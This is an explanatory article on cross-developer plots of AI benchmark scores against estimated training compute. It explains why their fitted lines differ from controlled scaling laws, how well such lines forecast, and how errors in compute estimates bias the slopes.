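# Plots of benchmark scores against training compute across different developers' models: what the fitted lines can and cannot show

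## What the plots show and what a scaling law claims

A cross-model plot is a scatter plot of AI models from different developers. The horizontal axis shows each model's estimated training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and the vertical axis shows its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. These plots usually include a fitted line. Machine learning researchers usually use "scaling law" to mean the regular fall in a model's error when one group trains the same kind of model at larger and larger scale. Readers often mistake the fitted line for a scaling law, but it is based on different evidence, because the models on a cross-model plot differ in their data, training methods and release dates as well as in compute.

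### An example from Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a typical chart of this kind in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025). The chart shows accuracy on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts did not. MATH Level 5 is the hardest part of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems.

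On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with fewer than 10^24 operations scored about as well as guessing would, and some scored worse. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. The slope on MATH Level 5 was about 17 points, with much more scatter around the line. Recent models such as DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4 and Mistral Small 3 beat older models trained with the same compute. Denain attributed this to algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of training. Many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, are missing from the trends because the institute had no estimate of their compute.

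The chart dates from 2025, but the table of results published with it stops at models released in October 2024. The best GPQA Diamond score in that table is 70%, for o1-preview. By 1 September 2026, the highest score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard was 95.45%, and Vals AI had stopped running the test on new models. On its *GPT-6 Astra* launch page, from the same month, OpenAI reports 96.0% for that model and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five competing or earlier models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated" because the best models score so close to the ceiling that the test hardly separates them. The 12-point slope therefore no longer applies to the newest models.

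### Reading the axes and the line

The horizontal axis measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most estimates come from a rule of thumb that multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and by the number of training tokens (the word fragments it processes in training). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

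The compute axis is logarithmic, so equal distances stand for equal ratios. Each factor of ten, or order of magnitude, is one unit on the axis. The step from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is as wide as the step from 10^25 to 10^26, though the second adds ten times as many operations. On a linear axis 38 centimetres long that ended at Llama 3.1-405B, every model below 10^24 FLOP would fall within the first centimetre. The models with compute estimates in Epoch AI's GPQA table range from 4.3 × 10^23 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than two orders of magnitude.

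Accuracy is the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. GPQA questions offer four options, so guessing earns about 25% on average, which is the practical floor. A model can still score lower if it cannot write its last line in the format the institute's prompt asked for, because it then loses marks even when it knows the answer. Yi-1.5-34B scored 6%. MATH Level 5 asks for a worked-out answer and offers no options, so its chance level is close to zero. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and a gap of three or four points between two models may be luck.

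A regression line summarises the points with two numbers:

score ≈ a + b × log10(C)

Here C is training compute, a sets the height of the line, and b is its slope, the number of benchmark points gained for each tenfold increase in compute. The usual fitting method, least squares, finds the a and b that minimize the sum of squared vertical distances between the plotted scores and the line. R² measures how much of the variation in scores the line accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared distances from the line to the sum of squared distances from the average score, so it is 1 when every score lies on the line and 0 when the line fits no better than the average.

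Twelve models in Epoch AI's table have both a MATH Level 5 score and a compute estimate. A least-squares line through them has a slope of roughly 10.5 points per factor of ten in compute and an R² of about 0.17, so compute accounts for around a sixth of the variation in their scores. The slope is well below the 17 points that Denain reported, presumably because his chart includes later models that the table lacks. Two reasonable lists of models compiled a few months apart can give quite different lines.

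The rest of the variation comes largely from the recipe. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses "recipe" for all the controllable parts of training a model, including its architecture and data. Models that share the central parts of a recipe form a family, such as Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, where the numbers are parameter counts in billions. Training has two broad stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, producing a base model. Post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, turns the base model into an assistant or a problem solver. Epoch AI tests the chat or instruct versions of models, so its scores reflect both stages.

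Three models in the MATH Level 5 table have nearly the same estimated training compute, about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3-70B scored 22%, Llama 3.1-70B 39% and Qwen2.5-72B 58%. The 36-point gap between the lowest and highest scores is more than twice the fitted increase in score for a tenfold increase in compute.

### A controlled scaling law

To fit a controlled scaling law, researchers fix one recipe, train a series of models with it at different scales, and measure each model's loss on text it has not seen. Loss, short for cross-entropy loss, measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The lower the probability the model gave to the token that actually came, the higher the loss. The approach goes back to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. According to König and colleagues, both groups found that loss follows a power law in model size and training set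 size, and that this relationship helps to choose the best recipe for a fixed compute budget.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of the curve:

L(C) = c / C^γ + h

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant h is the loss that no amount of compute can remove, since even a perfect predictor cannot always predict the next word. The term c / C^γ is the loss that compute can reduce. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this reducible loss by 10^(−γ), so if γ were 0.05, it would fall by about 11% each time. A plot of reducible loss against compute is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

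The formula hides a choice. A developer can spend extra compute on a larger model or on more training data, and Hoffmann and colleagues gave each its own term:

L(N, D) = a / N^α + b / D^β + e

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and e is the floor; a and b are new constants, unrelated to those in the regression line above. Since compute is roughly proportional to N × D, many pairs of N and D use the same compute but yield different losses. A curve in C alone therefore makes sense only with a rule for choosing N and D at each level of compute, and for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as models grow. The researchers choose that rule in advance and keep to it.

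A scaling law adds to such a fit the claim that the trend continues. König and colleagues point out that announcing a scaling law usually means claiming that results from small models carry over to large ones, which can only be checked by training a large model. Such checks have sometimes gone very well. Bi and colleagues, for example, accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. König and colleagues' review also collects failures, most of them in cases where the training recipe changed along the way. Several groups found that their scaling laws held only as long as the mix of pretraining data stayed the same, so even a law fitted under controlled conditions applies only to a particular recipe.

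### What changes on a cross-model plot

In the controlled experiment the researchers set the compute of every run, but the developers on a cross-model plot each chose their own, according to their money, chips and ambitions at the time. A company that can afford a very large run can probably also afford better data and more experienced staff, which raise scores even without more compute. Statisticians call this confounding.

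The recipe also varies from point to point, and the notation of Ruan and colleagues makes the consequence easy to see. For a model m in family f, they write the controlled law as

log(E_m) ≈ β_f × log(C_m) + α_f

where E is the error and C the compute. The slope β and the height α both carry the subscript f, because every family has its own. A pooled fit, one line through all the models on the plot, drops the subscript and forces every family to share one slope and one height. Ruan and colleagues conclude that public models from many families cannot serve directly as data for a compute scaling law, since families differ widely in how much capability they get out of a given amount of compute. Within single families they found orderly behaviour: a composite of several benchmark scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, with R² above 0.9. A family usually has only three to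 five members, though, and a line through so few points fits closely rather easily.

The plots also differ from scaling laws in their vertical axis, which shows accuracy instead of pretraining loss. Loss declines smoothly as models and datasets grow, but accuracy has a floor at chance and a ceiling at 100%. A straight line cannot fit accuracy near either limit. At the low end, for example, GPQA scores are flat below 10^24 FLOP. Some researchers therefore fit an S-shaped curve, which accounts for the limits but still combines models trained with different recipes. Even with a single recipe, attempts to extend controlled scaling laws from loss to benchmark scores have had mixed results.

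### Three readings of one line

A natural summary of the GPQA result, "performance increases by 12 points with every tenfold increase in compute," can mean at least three things.

Read as a description, the sentence covers only the models on the chart, and means that those with ten times the compute scored about 12 points higher on average. This can be true whether or not the extra compute caused the higher scores. It requires only that the compute estimates are reasonably accurate, that the models took the same test under comparable conditions, and that the list is a fair sample of the group the author wants to describe. Epoch AI's chart is weakest on the last condition because the best models are more likely to be missing.

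The line can also be used to predict a new model's score from its compute. This works even if compute does not cause the higher scores. If large budgets and good data continue to go together, compute will remain a useful signal of both. However, the prediction requires a new model from the same population as the old ones and a test on models not used in the fit, preferably later and larger ones.

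The population of AI models changes quickly. Suppose a reader in 2025 had extended the GPQA slope from Llama 3.1-405B, which scored 51% with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At 12 points per factor of ten in compute, reaching 89% would take about 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP. Vals AI has since measured 88.89% for Qwen 3.8 27B, which, judging by its name, has 27 billion parameters. By the rule of thumb for compute, a model of that size would need some 340 quadrillion training tokens to reach 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly twenty thousand times the 18 trillion used for Qwen2.5-72B. The two evaluators use different prompts, and their scores for the same older model can differ by a few points. GPT-4o mini, for example, scores 40% in Epoch AI's table and 44% in Vals AI's. But four points on the old line correspond to only about a factor of two in compute, so the prompts are unlikely to explain much of the gap. Qwen 3.8 27B comes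 from a later generation of training recipes, so the old line is a poor guide to its score.

Read as an effect, the line tells a developer what it would gain by giving its own recipe ten times the compute. This is a causal claim, and the one that matters for a decision about whether to pay for a larger run. König and colleagues define such an effect as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is a particular recipe, a is a change to it (here, ten times the compute, spent according to a stated rule), y(a) is the score with the change and y(∅) the score without it. The E stands for the average over random variation between training runs. Both scores belong to the same recipe. On a cross-model plot the point at 10^25 FLOP and the point at 10^24 FLOP usually belong to different ones, and the vertical distance between them contains the effect of compute together with the effect of every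 other difference. The direct evidence is a set of training runs in which only scale changes. Without it, an analyst has to assume that the other differences do not matter or that a statistical model has removed them, and the plot alone cannot confirm either assumption.

Pairs of models from one family come closer to the right comparison. From Llama 3.1-70B to Llama 3.1-405B, estimated compute rises by a factor of 4.8 and the MATH Level 5 score rises from 39% to 45%. That is about 9 points per factor of ten, compared with 17 for the pooled slope, so a developer that planned using the pooled slope would have expected nearly twice the gain. However, two models are far too few to settle the size of the effect, and Meta did not train them as an experiment.

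## Fitting one curve through many developers' models, and how well it predicts

A line fitted to many developers' models may still predict new models' scores well, even if it is a poor estimate of how scores would change with compute under a single training recipe. An analyst can test its predictions by fitting a curve to only the smaller models on a plot and comparing the results with the larger models' scores.

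### From a list of scores to a forecast

The analyst begins with models that have both a compute estimate and a score on the same benchmark, preferably from one evaluator using one prompt. On a multiple-choice test, the next step is to subtract what guessing would earn. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, use this formula:

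Q′ = (Q − Q_random) / (1 − Q_random)

Q is the measured accuracy and Q_random is the accuracy of guessing. On questions with four options, a score of 25% becomes 0, 62.5% becomes 0.5 and 100% becomes 1. Krajewski and colleagues estimated Q_random by training ten very small models and averaging their scores. Scores below chance become negative, so Yi-1.5-34B's 6% on GPQA Diamond becomes about −0.25.

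Then the analyst chooses a curve. The main alternative to a straight line is the logistic curve:

σ⁻¹(Q′) = β × log10(C) + α

The left side is the log-odds of the adjusted score, ln(Q′ / (1 − Q′)). It is 0 when the adjusted score is 0.5, and it goes to minus infinity as the score approaches 0 and to plus infinity as the score approaches 1. Each tenfold increase in compute C adds β to the log-odds, and α sets where the curve lies along the compute axis. Plotted as a score, the curve is S-shaped and stays between chance and 100%.

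To illustrate the difference, suppose a benchmark has four options per question and its scores follow a logistic curve exactly, with β = 2 and α = −48. The last column of the table gives the values of a straight line fitted to the three middle models.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Log-odds | Adjusted score | Score on the test | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | −4 | 1.8% | 26.3% | 5.4% |
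| 10^23 | −2 | 11.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| 10^24 | 0 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 10^25 | 2 | 88.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10^26 | 4 | 98.2% | 98.7% | 119.6% |

The line passes exactly through the three scores it was fitted to, so its R² is 1. But at ten times the compute of the largest fitted model it predicts an impossible 120%, and at a tenth of the compute of the smallest it predicts 5%, far below the score from random guessing. A line through the two smallest models predicts too low a score at 10^24 FLOP, 42% instead of the actual 62.5%.

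The logistic curve also has weaknesses. Near the ceiling, tiny differences in score become large differences in log-odds. Going from 98% to 99% adds as much as going from 50% to 67%. Minimizing errors in the scores instead of in the log-odds avoids this problem. Scores near chance are mostly noise, so Krajewski and colleagues fitted only models that beat guessing by at least five points. If every model on the plot scores low, the data give little indication of where the curve will bend. A test with wrong answers in its key also has a ceiling below 100%, which the formula doesn't account for.

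To test the forecast, the analyst fits the curve without the largest models, extends it to their compute, and averages the differences between predicted and actual scores. The analyst removes the largest models because removing a random fifth would mostly test whether the curve can predict scores at compute levels between those of the models used to fit it.

When a line is fitted to only a few models, its slope is uncertain even before any extrapolation. For the line through Epoch AI's twelve MATH Level 5 scores, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +27 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so those scores alone cannot rule out a slope of zero.

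### Early forecasts from published systems

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, fitted such curves to systems from across the research literature, well before the current generation of language models. They searched 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection, question answering, named-entity recognition (finding names in text) and machine translation. Many of the papers gave no details of their compute. Where they could, the researchers multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the running time. They plotted error rates against this figure with both axes logarithmic, where a straight line means

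C ∝ (1 / error)^p

On ImageNet, a test of recognising what a photograph shows, p was about 14, so halving the error would take 2^14, or about 16,000, times as much compute.

The best system at the time had an ImageNet error of 11.5%. Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% would take 10^28 FLOP and cost about $100 billion. They also tried an exponential curve, which fitted the existing systems about equally well but gave 10^36 FLOP and $10^19 for the same target, a hundred million times as much. They did not expect anyone to spend either amount, and argued that progress would have to come from more efficient methods.

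Thompson and colleagues revised their projections in 2022, after enlarging the search to 1,527 papers and refitting the curves. The best ImageNet error had fallen to 9.0%, an improvement that should have taken about thirty times as much compute according to the 2020 curve. The new curve put an error of 9.0% at around 10^23 FLOP, the same rounded figure that the old curve had given for 11.5%. The projected cost of reaching 5% fell from $100 billion to $1 billion.

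The change was far greater for object detection. The projected compute for a 30% error on the COCO benchmark fell a billionfold, from 10^32 FLOP in 2020 to 10^23 in 2022, and the exponent fell from around 50 to 16. The 2022 fit had an R² of 0.81 but used only 20 models. The projection for SQuAD 1.1, a question-answering test, went up. However, the two editions seem to have scored that test differently, since the error listed for the best system also rose.

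Better methods explain part of the shift. Thompson and colleagues estimated that three years of algorithmic progress had the same effect as a tenfold increase in compute, or a factor of about five over two years. The projections moved by factors of a hundred and a billion, so most of the change must have come from the slopes, which a new batch of papers was enough to alter. The 2020 curves described the systems of their day reasonably well but predicted poorly how much compute later systems would need.

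Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) extrapolated language models' scores across a tenfold increase in compute. The average over BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, was much easier to predict than individual tasks. Averaging cancels some of the quirks of single tasks and leaves what the tasks have in common, which seems to be closely tied to scale. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), analysed BIG-Bench Hard results from a public leaderboard and found that standard methods extract one dominant factor, which appears to be a stand-in for model size. Accurate forecasts of an aggregate score therefore don't show that a particular skill can be forecast equally well.

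### An experiment with professional workers

Training compute can also be plotted against the productivity of people using the models, rather than benchmark scores. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, each with one of 13 language models or with none. For each tenfold increase in the model's training compute, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades were 0.18 standard deviations higher.

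Another paper by Merali, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), reports a second experiment with a weaker result. Merali recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers and again randomly assigned each to one of 13 models or a control group. Their tasks included revising financial reports, analysing experiments and preparing slides. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time per task, but the p-value was about 0.31, meaning that a slope at least this large would occur about three times in ten even if compute made no difference. The 95% interval runs from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. A model's release date was a clearer predictor, with each later year associated with about 8% less time and a p-value of about 0.04.

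Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to compute and 44% to algorithmic progress. He multiplies the compute slope by the yearly growth in compute to get 4.8%, then attributes the rest of the 8.3% total to algorithmic progress. Any error in the slope therefore changes the split, as he acknowledges. The split also assumes that the slope measures the effect of compute alone, although the models with more compute differed in other ways.

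Randomly assigning workers to models ensures that better workers did not systematically end up with better models, so the comparison between models is fair. But nobody assigned compute to the models at random. Having 500 participants does not help much with this, because the slope still depends on only 13 models.

The slope also depended on whether the plotted grades were for models working alone or for people working with a model's help. When the models did the analytical and writing tasks alone, ten times the training compute was associated with a grade 0.51 points higher on a seven-point scale, a clear trend. When people did the same tasks with a model's help, the average grade stayed near 4.35 regardless of the model's training compute. The strongest models scored between 5 and 6 alone, so people using them produced worse work than the models did by themselves.

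Merali nevertheless extends the 8% yearly trend over the next decade and predicts that US productivity will rise by about 20%. This forecast assumes that the trend across 13 existing models will hold for future models. Thompson and colleagues' projections made the same kind of assumption and proved wrong within two years.

### Is the benchmark or the mix of developers to blame?

A forecast can be poor because the models differ too much in recipe, or because the benchmark score is hard to predict even for a single recipe. Studies of models that share a recipe can separate these two causes, because they remove the differences between developers.

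In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced how evaluators calculate scores for five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The model assigns the correct answer a probability among everything it could write. The evaluator then rescales the probabilities of the listed options so that they add up to 1, and marks the question as right if the correct option has the highest probability.

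At each step, the researchers measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute within a model family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the starting probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and the final marking weakened the correlation further.

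Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to forecast because it depends partly on how a model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if the other three options get 0.2 each, but wrongly if one of them gets the remaining 0.6. A forecast of accuracy therefore also has to predict how the probability of each wrong option will change. Schaeffer and colleagues add that these changes do not simply cancel out over many questions.

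Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, scattered widely or showed no trend. Results also depended on the experimental setup. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' experiments but followed a clean trend in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices and different model designs.

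Krajewski and colleagues disagree. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters with one recipe, keeping the data mixture and the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. Their curve is

−log(Q′) = A / C^α

where A and α take different values for each benchmark. This too can produce an S shape. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions missed by 2.0 percentage points on average. The worst case was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with an average miss of 5.6 points.

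Differences in method explain some of the apparent conflict between these findings. Schaeffer and colleagues studied single questions, while Krajewski and colleagues predicted the average over a whole test, which can change smoothly even when individual answers do not. Lourie and colleagues related scores to pretraining loss instead of compute, and counted a task as predictable only if it came close to a straight line after a simple transformation. A task with an S-shaped curve could fail that criterion and still fit Krajewski and colleagues' formula. Krajewski and colleagues also left out scores near chance and chose popular benchmarks, whereas Lourie and colleagues' 46 tasks included many on which models of that size made little progress. Krajewski and colleagues' results show that accuracy can be predictable under favourable conditions, over slightly less than one order of magnitude of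 compute.

The most important of those conditions is probably the data. Krajewski and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same training setup on C4, a collection of web text. Scores on eight general benchmarks still followed the curve, but on code and mathematics the models did no better than chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of research on small models, cites a similar finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues: pretraining loss corresponded to capability despite changes in scale, architecture and tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), provided that the pretraining data stayed the same. Different developers almost never train on the same data, so a plot across their models does not meet this condition.

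For modern models, mixing developers' recipes seems to cause more prediction error than benchmark noise does. Within one recipe, the Apple team's forecasts missed by two points on average and by less than six on the hardest benchmark. Across developers, Llama 3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B scored 36 points apart on MATH Level 5 despite their nearly equal compute. A curve based on compute alone would predict about the same score for both, so even the best prediction would miss at least one of them by about 18 points. This comparison is rough because the benchmarks differ and these two models had been through post-training, while the Apple models had not. Benchmark noise matters more for single tasks, small tests and scores near chance.

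A line fitted to one family may not forecast well either. Thompson and colleagues compared their pooled ImageNet slope with those of separate families, measuring compute as the operations needed to run a model once. The exponent was about 12 for the field as a whole and 5.3 for a family called NASNet, which therefore seemed to need far less extra compute for each improvement. If that trend had continued, a NASNet as large as one of the biggest vision models would have reached an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than any existing system. The researchers doubted that it would, and suspected that NASNet's error fell so steeply mainly because its small models were poor.

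### Why a high R² does not validate an extrapolation

R² is calculated from the models used in the fit, so it doesn't measure how well the line predicts other models. It also depends on how widely the fitted models are spread in compute. If the line rises 12 points per tenfold increase in compute and scores scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10 points, R² is about 0.26 when the standard deviation of compute is half an order of magnitude, and about 0.76 when it is one and a half orders. The typical miss is 10 points in both cases. A chart that includes many tiny models can therefore have a high R² and still be of little use for comparing the large ones.

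A more flexible curve also tends to raise R², because it can follow chance variation in the data. Krajewski and colleagues compared their two-parameter curve with a six-parameter one that allows for a change of slope. The flexible curve had a higher average R² on the fitted runs (0.993 against 0.986), but its predictions for larger runs had a higher average relative error (2.7% against 2.0%). Each curve predicted better on six of the twelve benchmarks, so R² did not reliably indicate which would predict better.

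A curve fitted across models has the further problem that the next model may come from a new developer or use a recipe that none of the fitted models shared. Holding out the largest models tests only part of this, because smaller models from the same families often remain in the fit. A stricter test is to hold out whole families, or every model released after a certain date, and report both the average error in points and how far the curve was extrapolated. Even then, the result applies only to extrapolations of similar size, so good predictions over a sevenfold increase in compute don't show that the curve will hold over a thousandfold increase.

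## How training compute is estimated and what it leaves out

The fits so far treat each model's training compute as a known number, but few developers publish it. Outsiders usually have to estimate it, with errors that range from a few per cent to a factor of thirty. These errors can change both the slope of a fitted line and the scatter around it. Most estimates also cover little besides pretraining, although much of the work that has raised scores since late 2024 happens after pretraining.

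### Where 6ND comes from

The rule C ≈ 6ND comes from counting the arithmetic needed to train on one token of text. Nearly all of a model's N parameters are weights in large matrices. In the forward pass, which predicts the next token, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the product to a running total. That is two operations per weight, or 2N per token.

In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the weights to reduce the error. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this costs about twice as much. For each layer of the model, the computer calculates how the error depends on the layer's weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs. Each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the two together add 4N. Over D tokens, the total is

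C ≈ (2N + 4N) × D = 6ND

If a developer trains on the same text twice, D counts it twice. For three of Meta's models the rule gives these values:

| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Compute (6ND) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 7 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^12 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 286 |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^12 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 29 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 × 10^9 | 15 × 10^12 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1,875 |

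Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 8B differ in training compute by only 0.07 orders of magnitude, so on most charts their points would be at about the same place on the horizontal axis. But Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters, and Llama 3 8B was trained on more than seven times as much text. In the data that Ruan and colleagues collected, Llama 2 70B scores higher on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects (70% to 66%), while Llama 3 8B scores higher on the programming problems of HumanEval (38% to 30%). Llama 3 8B also needs only about a ninth as many operations to produce a token, because that takes just a forward pass, or about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. A developer that expects many users may therefore prefer a small model with a long training run.

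The rule leaves out some operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), which used the rule, dropped a term for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. In a standard design, the ratio of dropped to counted operations is n / (12d), where n is the number of tokens the model handles at once and d is its width, the number of values that represent each token. If n equals d, the dropped term would add about 8% to the estimate. If n is twelve times d, the true count is double the estimate.

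Researchers also count parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while Hoffmann and colleagues included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference, which matters mostly for tiny models. The smallest model in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) has 5.2 million parameters with embeddings and 0.33 million without, so excluding them would move it left on the compute axis by a factor of about 16. For the largest model, with 902 million parameters, the two counts differ by 8%.

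Analysts can make a much bigger mistake with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active at a time. Epoch AI used the active parameters to estimate its training compute at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total instead would overestimate it by a factor of eleven.

### Estimates from hardware, cost and guesswork

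If a developer discloses its hardware but not its data, an analyst can multiply four numbers instead:

C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for the institute's database of models, says it is typically 30–50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for memory and for each other. The institute estimated that training the image model ImageGPT took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP, based on a reported 2,500 days of work on one V100 chip. It assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, at which the chip's peak is 125 trillion operations per second.

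Epoch AI prefers to count operations, since hardware estimates usually require guessing utilisation. Its analysis of what drives the growth of training compute had utilisation figures for only 22 models. The two methods agree well for some models, such as Llama 2 70B, where the hardware method gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP and counting operations with 6ND gives 8.4 × 10^23. They agree less well for others, such as Llama 3-70B, where the hardware method gives 9.8 × 10^24 and 6ND gives 6.3 × 10^24. Epoch AI recorded the geometric mean of those two estimates, 7.9 × 10^24. The same table lists Hermes 2 Theta Llama-3 70B, which Nous Research made by training Llama 3-70B further, at 6.3 × 10^24. A derived model cannot have used less compute than the model it came from, so the gap must come from the mix of methods.

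Estimates for closed models rest on weaker evidence because their developers keep the details private. The estimate for Mistral Large is based on a press report that it cost under 20 million euros. An outsider's guess of 1.90 euros per chip-hour and an assumed utilisation of 30% give 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. For GLM-4, a model from Zhipu AI, the analysts knew roughly how many tokens it was trained on but not its size, so they used a speculative figure of 200 billion parameters from another source.

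The institute gives its estimates one of three labels, each representing a 90% confidence interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more precise than the label indicates. The documentation lists GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative", but the note beside GPT-4 in the benchmark table gives a much narrower interval, from 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

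### Compute values inferred from benchmark scores

Epoch AI also estimates some models' training compute from their benchmark scores. When it knows little about a model's size, data or hardware, it fits an S-shaped curve for each of several benchmarks, using the scores of other models whose compute is known. It then uses the curves to estimate the compute typical of models with such scores. The analysts check the method on held-out scores and combine the result with anything they know about the developer's resources. For leading models from 2024, they fitted the curves only to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family.

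Compute values imputed from benchmark scores are circular on a cross-model plot. Suppose a developer finds a better training recipe and uses 10^24 FLOP to reach a score for which other developers needed 10^25. The imputation would place its model at about 10^25, close to the line, and hide the recipe's advantage. The documentation therefore tells users to exclude these models from any analysis of benchmarks against compute, and a field in the database identifies them. None of the notes in the GPQA and MATH table mentions an imputed value.

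Ignoring this advice can make a fit look much more certain than it is. The line through the twelve MATH Level 5 scores has an R² of 0.17, and the 95% interval for its slope runs from −6 to +27. Adding twelve imaginary models with the same spread of compute, imputed so that they lie exactly on the line, leaves the slope unchanged but raises R² to 0.29 and narrows the interval to roughly 3 to 18. The data then appear to rule out a slope of zero, even though nobody has measured the compute of any additional model.

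An analyst's judgement can also introduce a milder circularity. According to the institute's notes, GLM-4 performs close to GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4, though its compute is unknown and the institute left that entry blank. An analyst who let such remarks influence a guess about a model's compute would build part of the expected trend into the data.

### How errors in compute change the slope

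Even errors that have nothing to do with the scores affect the line. Let x be the logarithm of a model's true compute and y its score, which rises with x at slope β. The analyst knows only w = x + u, where u is a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to x and to the score. As *Error-in-Variables Problem* (2025) derives, the fitted slope is then

Cov(y, w) / Var(w) = β × Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

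Random errors in the compute estimates make the fitted line flatter. Its slope is the covariance of compute and score divided by the variance of compute, and the errors increase the variance without changing the covariance. On the chart, they spread the points sideways, so the same rise in score extends over a wider range of compute. This happens even if the errors average zero, and a larger sample does not prevent it. *Random measurement error and regression dilution bias*, an article for medical researchers, reports that many people expect the effect of such errors on the slope to cancel out. Random errors in the scores are less harmful, since they add scatter but do not tilt the line on average.

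The confidence labels indicate how large the effect could be. If errors in log compute follow a normal distribution, a 90% interval of ±0.5 orders of magnitude corresponds to a standard deviation (SD) of about 0.3. The next table shows the factor that multiplies the true slope for a plot where true compute has an SD of 0.8 orders of magnitude, and for a similar plot limited to frontier models, where the SD is 0.3.

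| Label for every model | SD of error | Factor, wide plot (SD 0.8) | Factor, frontier only (SD 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Likely | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Speculative | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

With Confident estimates, a true slope of 12 points would appear as 10.5 on the wide plot and as 6 on the frontier plot. A flatter line among the newest and largest models is therefore weak evidence that returns to compute are falling.

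An analyst who knows the size of the errors can undo the flattening by dividing the fitted slope by the factor. The recorded compute of the twelve MATH models has an SD of about 0.6. If the errors in those figures had an SD of 0.3, the factor would be 0.75 and the corrected slope would be about 14 points instead of 10.5. Most of these models have published parameter and token counts, so the errors are probably smaller. The correction is also small compared with the width of the confidence interval.

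The slope flattened by errors in the compute estimates is the right one for predicting a new model's score from a similarly rough estimate of its compute. A developer that knows exactly how much compute it will use needs the corrected slope, though the correction does not remove the effect of confounding.

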